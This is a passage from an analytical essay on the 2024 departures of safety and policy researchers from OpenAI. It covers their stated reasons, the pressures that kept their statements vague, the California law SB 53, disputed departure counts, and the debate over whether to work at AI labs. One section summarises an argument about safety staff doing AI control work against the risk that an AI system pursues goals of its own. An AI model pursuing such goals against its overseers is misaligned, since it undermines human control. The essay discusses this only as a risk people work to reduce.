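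But the duty of confidentiality does not explain every omission. Ngo could have named the board crisis, and Campbell could have named the change of directors, since newspapers around the world had reported both. Kokotajlo, who was still under his original confidentiality agreement, told a reporter about a private conversation with Altman and about how the safety board worked. Either the agreement did not cover these things or he judged that OpenAI would not enforce it. Someone willing to take that risk could say much more than the farewells did.

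Former employees may still have had a financial reason to be careful about what they said after OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel their equity. CNBC found that in at least two share sales, OpenAI had let former employees sell at most $2 million worth of units, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. The company's documents also let it buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Staff had told the US tax authorities that the units were worth $0 when they received them, so some wanted to know whether OpenAI could take them for nothing. OpenAI said it had never done so. In late May, one former employee asked whether the company would ever exclude people from its sales, and had still not received an answer when CNBC published its report.

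Nothing directly connects these worries to the autumn statements. Brundage, Ngo and Campbell did not say what equity they held or whether it affected what they wrote. Ngo and Campbell signed a court brief hostile to OpenAI about five months later, so if fear for their equity kept them quiet in November, it no longer did by then.

The evidence of fear of retaliation is stronger, though mainly among people who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that current employees signed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. They had a recent example in Leopold Aschenbrenner. By his account, he sent the directors a memo criticising OpenAI's security after a major security incident, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for it. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI said it fired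 him for a leak, and Aschenbrenner's account is one side of a dispute. But colleagues who believed him would have learned to be careful even about what they told the board.

In early June 2024, an employee who had just resigned wrote in a company-wide Slack channel that, after hearing the leadership's answers about the exit agreements, "my trust in them has been completely broken". This was much blunter than what Ngo and Campbell wrote to the same colleagues in November.

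Achiam described a milder form of pressure, although he meant it as praise. He wrote that staff at the leading laboratories had always been free to worry about AGI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only limit. Even if Achiam was right, people who had worked under that rule for years would tend to write farewells like those of the five, with grave general warnings and no specifics.

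Loyalty probably also kept the statements vague. In a small group, everyone would know who had made a decision, so a former employee who described a botched safety review might embarrass a friend who had done their best with too little time. Even Kokotajlo, the harshest of the five, ended his June thread with "much love and respect" for his former colleagues. Staying vague would also have protected friends still at OpenAI from the informal pressure that Beth Barnes described.

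Brundage had the clearest prospect of working with OpenAI again, since he was considering its offer to support his next project. Ngo and Campbell didn't announce projects that needed the company's help, but anyone who stays in such a small field may one day want access to an AI lab's models or people.

Finally, some of them may have had no incident to report. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the letter under his own name, stressed that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust. Brundage's reasons did not require a scandal either, since a job can limit someone's research too much without anyone misbehaving. Ngo wrote that his questions were unanswered, and if he meant that literally, he left out the details because he did not have them.

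This last explanation is less comfortable for OpenAI's critics than the others, and it deserves more weight than they usually give it. Newton complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or policies. Confidentiality can excuse that in any one case, but it also prevents readers from telling whether a person is withholding something serious or has only a bad feeling about the company.

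### What had changed by 2026

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill that Kokotajlo and Saunders had supported. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, whose protections took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage severe risks at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

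The law partly addresses the complaint that whistleblower protection does not cover lawful risks. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who sees the company ignoring its own framework now has a violation to report. Hilton said in 2024 that an employee who realised OpenAI had broken a safety commitment had "no one to turn to but the company itself". The Indian test was, by Campbell's account, not dangerous enough to count as a catastrophic risk, but skipping a review that a published framework promised might count as a violation.

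SB 53 would have made little difference to the five statements. It protects reports to officials and managers, not essays on Substack, and it is unclear how many policy researchers hold the kind of job it covers. OpenAI went further in one respect by dropping its ban on criticism for departing staff in general. Neither the law nor OpenAI's changes released anyone from the ordinary duty to keep company secrets. The lawsuit has so far revealed more details than either, since Campbell and Murati both described safety reviews in answer to lawyers' questions.

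### Those who gave no reason

Many people left without explaining why. By Kokotajlo's count, which Nolan (2025) repeats, nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left by August 2024. Only two of the five people compared here had left by then.

Cullen O'Keefe, who moved to the Institute for Law & AI, is the most interesting of those who stayed silent because he said he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI". He could therefore have criticised the company, within the limits of confidentiality, but did not. His new job doesn't show whether he had no serious complaint and wanted to do legal research somewhere better suited to it, or had a complaint and preferred to keep it private.

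A leaver's silence can be mistaken for contentment. Saunders at first answered "no comment", so anyone classifying the leavers in May would have wrongly counted him as content. By June 2024 he was telling the New York Times that he had not signed up for a company that would release things, "see what happens and fix them afterward".

The public statements may be a biased sample, because people who explain why they left may have different reasons from those who don't. Suppose ten people leave and five of them have a serious complaint. If four of those five speak out and only one of the others does, four of the five public statements will be complaints, although only half of the leavers had one. But if fear keeps most of the people with complaints quiet while the contented ones publish warm farewells, the company will look better than it was.

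Both effects were probably at work at OpenAI, and their relative size is unknown. Kokotajlo had a grievance strong enough to risk most of his family's wealth, which is unusual. Brundage wanted collaborators for a new project he was announcing, so he had a reason to publish unrelated to any complaint. People who left for a better salary had no reason to write an essay about it. Four anonymous signatories who still worked at OpenAI were worried enough to sign a public letter but had not left, so a count of resignations misses people like them.

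### Reasons on leaving and reasons later

Researchers have studied a related problem in exit interviews. In 1985 Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso compared the reasons people gave on leaving a job with the reasons they gave eighteen months later. In the figures that later writers usually quote, the share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%, while the share who blamed their supervisors rose from 4% to 24%. People had apparently given a safe, impersonal reason while they still wanted a good reference.

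Ngo and Campbell also became more pointed with time, while Brundage did not revise his reasons. But the comparison with ordinary exit interviews is limited, because those are private conversations with the employer. The five published their statements or expected them to spread, and readers who admired candour might have rewarded them for it. None of them needed a reference as badly as an ordinary employee does. The later answers in such a study are not necessarily the true ones either, because after eighteen months people have talked to former colleagues, read news about their old company and settled on an explanation. Campbell had almost as long before she testified.

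## How observers read the departures

Because the five named so few incidents, readers had to decide for themselves what the departures meant. Most journalists saw a single pattern of staff who cared about safety giving up on OpenAI one after another. Some people who work on AI safety thought those who left had mostly found better places to do their research. A few readers doubted that the number of departures was unusual.

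### Headlines and what the leavers wrote

In the autumn of 2024 three publications used the phrase "yet another" in reporting departures from OpenAI. Meyer's headline in Fortune on 24 October described Brundage as "yet another AI safety expert" to leave the company. Three weeks later Transformer called Ngo "yet another AI safety researcher", and Futurism began its report on Campbell by saying that "yet another OpenAI researcher" had left "amid concerns about its safety practices". Anyone who read only these lines would think that all three had resigned for the same reason.

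Meyer's article is fairer to Brundage than its headline is. He wrote that the essay took no "overt swipes" at OpenAI and that its complaints about cutting corners concerned AI companies in general. But he also described many of the year's resignations as "either explicitly or likely related to the company's shifting stance on AI safety", which groups people who cited safety with people whose reasons a reporter had guessed. His examples include Sutskever, who had predicted in his farewell that OpenAI would build safe AGI. The article also pairs Brundage with Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had a serious complaint that none of the five shared. Balaji left in August because he had concluded that OpenAI broke copyright law when it trained its models and that chatbots did more harm than good.

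Transformer reported that Ngo had other reasons for leaving and had enjoyed his time at the company. Its list of earlier departures is less careful, mixing people who chose to leave with people who were fired. It includes Saunders, who had lost trust in OpenAI; O'Keefe, who gave no public explanation; and Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had fired for allegedly leaking information.

Saying that Campbell left "amid" some concerns mentions the two together without claiming that one caused the other. In her message, the closest she came to such concerns was to advise colleagues that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. By 2026 the link had become firmer. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported her as believing that OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety, and a reader who knew only that article would assume she had quit for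 that reason. In 2024, the reasons she gave were the loss of her team and of a close colleague.

The pattern fits Kokotajlo best, since he said he left because he expected OpenAI to behave irresponsibly. In May, Sigal Samuel of Vox had offered the narrower explanation that safety staff no longer trusted Altman. Her explanation fits Ngo's case better than the autumn headlines do, because he later named untrustworthy leaders as a significant factor and ruled out bad safety policies as a reason.

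The newsletter Obsolete argued more carefully that the departures formed a pattern. Its headline on Brundage's exit, "End of an Era", came from a post by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge existential risk researcher and longtime collaborator of Brundage. The article put the resignation alongside events that Brundage did not mention, such as OpenAI's removal of Aleksander Madry from a senior safety role in July. According to the newsletter, the company gave Madry's safety duties to another team and in effect lowered their priority.

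Obsolete accepted that Brundage might really have few complaints, and explained why someone with many might keep quiet. A safety researcher who attacks OpenAI in public pressures the company and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages careful people from applying for jobs there. Losing those recruits matters little if the leaders will never listen, because the recruits would have changed nothing, but it could matter a great deal if the leaders can still be persuaded. A person who thought OpenAI could improve would therefore have a reason to leave politely.

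Obsolete's suggestion that Brundage was polite to avoid frightening off recruits would explain his tone, and it fits the importance he gave to OpenAI's culture. But the argument counts both criticism and the absence of criticism as signs of discontent. His later behaviour is some evidence against it, because he criticised OpenAI sharply in public within a few months, which someone determined not to frighten off recruits would probably have avoided. If Obsolete is right about why he was polite, he must also have thought the company was still worth improving.

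One reader of the newsletter, who had co-written an account of the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, described a danger that does not depend on anyone's motives. The reader said BP became the most efficient oil producer in the Gulf of Mexico by removing every redundancy, until nobody was left who could say no or warn senior managers. If OpenAI was losing the people who did that job, whether it replaced them matters more than whether they left in anger or for better work, but the reports on the five rarely looked into replacements.

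### Leaving in protest or for better work

People who work on AI safety argued more directly about motives in late January 2025, in the LessWrong comments on Shlegeris's post about ten worried people inside a careless AI company. One user, apparently called Scott, asked whether the post implied that fewer safety people should quit leading AI companies "to protest poor safety policies". Other commenters disagreed about whether anyone had quit for that reason.

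Shlegeris, who researches AI safety at Redwood Research, said he had talked to many people who left because they thought their company was not cautious enough. He wouldn't usually say they had left in protest, because most had not directly criticised the company afterwards. In his experience, most had found the company very unpleasant to work at and thought their research would go better elsewhere. A user the others call Zac said that one or two people had quit a leading company in protest, and believed that none of them had seen staying as a workable option.

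Another user thought that around six people had called out OpenAI's "reckless attitude towards risk" when announcing their exits. This user agreed that it was hard to say people had quit to protest, but said they had "definitely used their leaving to protest". The distinction is a good one, since a person can leave for a better job and still criticise the old one. The user named Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ngo, Adler and Brundage as examples of people who had left with a prominent public message, and someone else added Campbell.

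Judging by what they wrote when they left, fewer than six of these staff accused OpenAI of recklessness. Kokotajlo accused the company of rushing ahead. Saunders at first gave no explanation, and Adler's phrase "very risky gamble" referred mainly to the race between companies. Ngo and Campbell voiced unease, and Brundage said no company was ready for AGI, but none of the three called OpenAI reckless.

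Zac replied that neither Brundage's nor Ngo's stated reasons had included safety policies. The other commenter agreed about Brundage's statement but said that his writing since then had contained "a lot of harsh words for OpenAI", and that this made the connection clear. The commenter read Ngo's message very differently from Zac, and admitted that the inference about Brundage involved "some tea-leaf reading". That inference was speculative, since the comment cites no particular post and Brundage's criticism of OpenAI over the history of GPT-2 came in March, after this exchange. Harsh words in January would also be weak evidence of why he resigned in October, because he could have been responding to what the company had done since he left.

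Ngo settled the question about himself by distinguishing between untrustworthy leaders and bad safety policies. Scott then explained that he had meant "safety policies" in a wider sense, and thought he and Zac might have been talking past each other.

The number of people who complained about safety policies when they left depends heavily on what the term covers. If it covers only measures that directly reduce the danger from AI, Kokotajlo and Krueger are the only two, and Krueger complained partly by endorsing Leike. If it also covers how a company treats its critics and explains its decisions, Ngo counts too. Campbell also counts if keeping a team to prepare for AGI is a safety policy. Brundage counts only if the term includes OpenAI's rules on what its researchers may publish, which would be a very broad use of it.

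The two camps also disagreed less than they seemed to. Zac counted people who "no longer trust the lab to behave responsibly" among those who leave to be more effective elsewhere, and Kokotajlo wrote almost exactly that on his profile. So saying that people left to do better work elsewhere does not by itself clear OpenAI, since they may expect to do better elsewhere because the company won't act on their work. It clears OpenAI only in cases like Brundage's wish for independence, which no AI company could have satisfied.

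One participant raised a more cynical possibility, that people might say they quit over safety because it sounds better than quitting over poor performance. Nothing public suggests that any of the five did this, and Ngo even denied leaving over safety policies.

### Counting the departures

Observers relied most on Kokotajlo's estimate from August 2024. He told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, so nearly half had left. He could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it.

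The number grew as other writers repeated it. Goldman's headline gave the figure as "nearly half" and attributed it to a former researcher. Two months later, Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, a term that could include people who test current products. Obsolete cited Fortune for the claim that more than half of the employees focused on AGI safety had left, although the original figure was below half. Neither Meyer nor Obsolete mentioned that the figure was one former employee's estimate.

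It is also unclear whom Kokotajlo counted. About six months before he resigned, Leike had said that Superalignment had around 20 people, so most of a total of 30 would be technical researchers. Goldman named Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and eight others who left. Adding Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, O'Keefe and Ryan Lowe, who had all left by May and are on Transformer's list, makes 16 people, more than the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply. He must have left some of them out, perhaps because he did not regard them as AGI safety staff.

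Who counted as a safety person also changed. In May, Zvi Mowshowitz asked three chatbots to rank OpenAI's current and former employees by their importance to AGI safety, and found that over 70% of the people they named had left. He took this as a sign that something was badly wrong. The five who remained were Altman, John Schulman, Alec Radford, Jeff Wu and Brundage, and he noted that none of them had obvious "safety branding". Within six months three of the five had resigned. Goldman listed Wu and Schulman among the departing AGI safety researchers, and Obsolete called Brundage one of the last of the company's "AI safety old guard". The three therefore supported the claim that safety people leave both while they stayed, when they were not counted as safety people, and after they resigned, when they were. Different writers chose the labels, so nobody was being inconsistent on purpose, but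 if people are counted as safety staff only once they leave, the pattern will always seem to be growing.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that a figure for safety staff means little without a comparison group. The commenter repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, asking about people working on AGI capabilities instead of AGI safety, and found that 60% of the capabilities group had also left. The commenter still found the departures alarming, but warned that either side could exaggerate them by accident.

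The objection is sound, although the evidence on both sides is poor. A chatbot asked for important employees will tend to name famous ones, and famous researchers are best able to start a company or get an offer from a rival. The lists also draw on everyone who ever worked at OpenAI, so they show how many had left since 2015, not how fast people were leaving in 2024. If the lists were ten names long, the gap between 60% and 70% would be one person.

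Obsolete's check on Brundage's co-authors allows a slightly better comparison. If the 24 of 29 who had gone by October 2024 left at a steady rate, the rate was roughly 30% a year. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that 47% of the AGI safety staff left in about eight months, which is much faster even if his count was off by a few people. But the 29 are not a proper comparison group, because they include policy and safety researchers as well as people who built models, and the newsletter noted that it may have counted some of them twice. Kokotajlo's figure also covers the months in which OpenAI closed Superalignment, and closing any team temporarily increases departures.

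OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people were on each research team, including capabilities teams for comparison, at the start of every month from 2022 to 2024, and how many resigned, were dismissed or moved to another team. The comparison would need to account for how long people had worked there, since those whose equity has vested find it easier to leave. OpenAI does not appear to have published these figures. An outsider could make a rougher comparison by taking the author lists of safety and capabilities papers from the same year and checking who still works at the company.

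Even if safety and capabilities staff left at equal rates, that would not prove that nothing was wrong. Murati, McGrew and Zoph all left in September, which Transformer presented as a sign that the trouble had spread beyond safety staff. Someone who thinks the numbers are unremarkable could cite the same three exits as evidence that senior people often leave fast-growing companies. A departure rate doesn't show whether capabilities staff left for ordinary reasons or because they too distrusted Altman.

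### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has not published an explanation of the departures as a group. Its spokespeople and executives responded to each one separately, and they were generally friendlier to people who had been less critical. The company said it was "confident" that Brundage would "continue to raise the bar" for policymaking in industry and government. When Leike criticized its priorities, Altman agreed that there was more to do. When former staff opposed its restructuring in 2025, a spokesperson pointed out that some of them now worked for a competitor.

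OpenAI's response to Kokotajlo's count was its least informative. The company did not reply before Goldman published her article, and the next day it sent nearly the same statement it had made in June about the Right to Warn letter. The statement neither confirmed nor disputed his estimate, although OpenAI had the real numbers.

OpenAI maintained that other people would continue the work. After closing Superalignment in May, it announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects, and it later appointed Kolter to its board. It divided AGI Readiness among other teams, though Meyer noted that Brundage did not say in his announcement what staff other than the economists would do.

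Kokotajlo, who had no wish to flatter the company, supports part of this account. He told Goldman that he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI and that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. He also said that people who thought mainly about AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". Both statements may be true. A researcher who joins a larger team can continue a project, but now has a manager with other priorities and no senior person whose main job is to argue for the work. Campbell's evidence at the trial also supports this, since she found no post that let her concentrate on her subjects.

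OpenAI's account is therefore a better response to the charge that it stopped the work entirely than to the charge that it cared less about it. To judge the second charge, an outsider would need to know how many people worked on these questions before and after each reorganisation, and whether executives still asked for their advice.

### The argument about working there

After Sutskever resigned, participants in an online discussion among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, debated whether the careers organisation 80,000 Hours should still recommend jobs at OpenAI. One argued that if the company had gone badly wrong, it presumably needed more safety-conscious employees, not fewer. Another replied that the people who quit must have thought of this, which made their decision to leave more alarming.

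Shlegeris made the case for staying in much more detail in his 2025 post. He imagined a company in a hurry whose leaders say the right things about AI risk but don't take seriously the danger that an AI system will pursue goals of its own. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little influence, so they can only do things that need few resources and don't get in anyone else's way, using perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. He thought they could still substantially reduce the danger by collecting evidence of risk, adding safety measures to the company's internal use of AI and doing research on controlling it. "Ten is much better than zero," he wrote. He added that outside researchers could help by developing methods simple enough for such a small group to use.

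The best objections came from people who doubted that the ten would get anything done. A user called Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, wrote that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, and guessed that the group would get nearer 0.3% of the computing power than 3%. His doubt is reasonable, since even OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-led by the chief scientist, reportedly received only 1% to 2%, and ten employees without such backing could hardly expect more. Rohin still thought that useful safety work was possible with 0.3%. Other participants feared that a company might keep information from the group, or decide that people worried about AI risk cause trouble and stop hiring them.

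This debate was about technical staff and applies only partly to governance staff. A policy adviser needs someone to act on the advice, but doesn't need a share of the computing power. The best argument that OpenAI can act on such advice is the influence Brundage's teams had on how it released its models, while Kokotajlo's failed appeal to Altman is the best argument that it often doesn't.

Kokotajlo also described a pressure on those who stay. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. He was therefore not surprised that each company concluded that humanity would be better off if that company won the race to AGI. This pressure can support staying, because every sceptic who leaves makes the majority more uniform, or leaving, because a sceptic who remains may slowly come to agree with the majority.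 One LessWrong commenter described a friend who had thought hard about working at OpenAI and decided it was good for safety, then quit and within months was aghast at concerns they had dismissed.

Several people took the resignations as evidence that insiders achieve little, because the leavers knew the company and had concluded that they could do no more there. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because employees who think they have influence tend to stay and say nothing in public, so outsiders hear mostly from those who were disappointed. Of the five, only Kokotajlo described trying and failing to change OpenAI's course. Ngo doubted that anyone could reliably make AGI go well, which is as much a reason to be wary of other AI jobs as of jobs at OpenAI.

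Zac gave a different reason against using the departures as career advice. If people left because they could do more good elsewhere, he argued, it does not follow that fewer of them should have gone. Another participant said the question depended on whether safety-minded employees have any effect and what else they could be doing. The answers vary from person to person. Shlegeris usually advised people against leaving a company that had very few safety staff, but said his advice depended on their skills and the argument was much weaker at Anthropic, which already had many.

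Of the five, only Brundage gave general advice in his departure statement about whether to join OpenAI, and Meyer was one of the few journalists to report it. Brundage advised people to join, provided they took seriously how their actions and statements would shape the company's culture. He made an exception for some policy research, so a security engineer and a governance researcher who both followed his advice might reasonably make opposite decisions.
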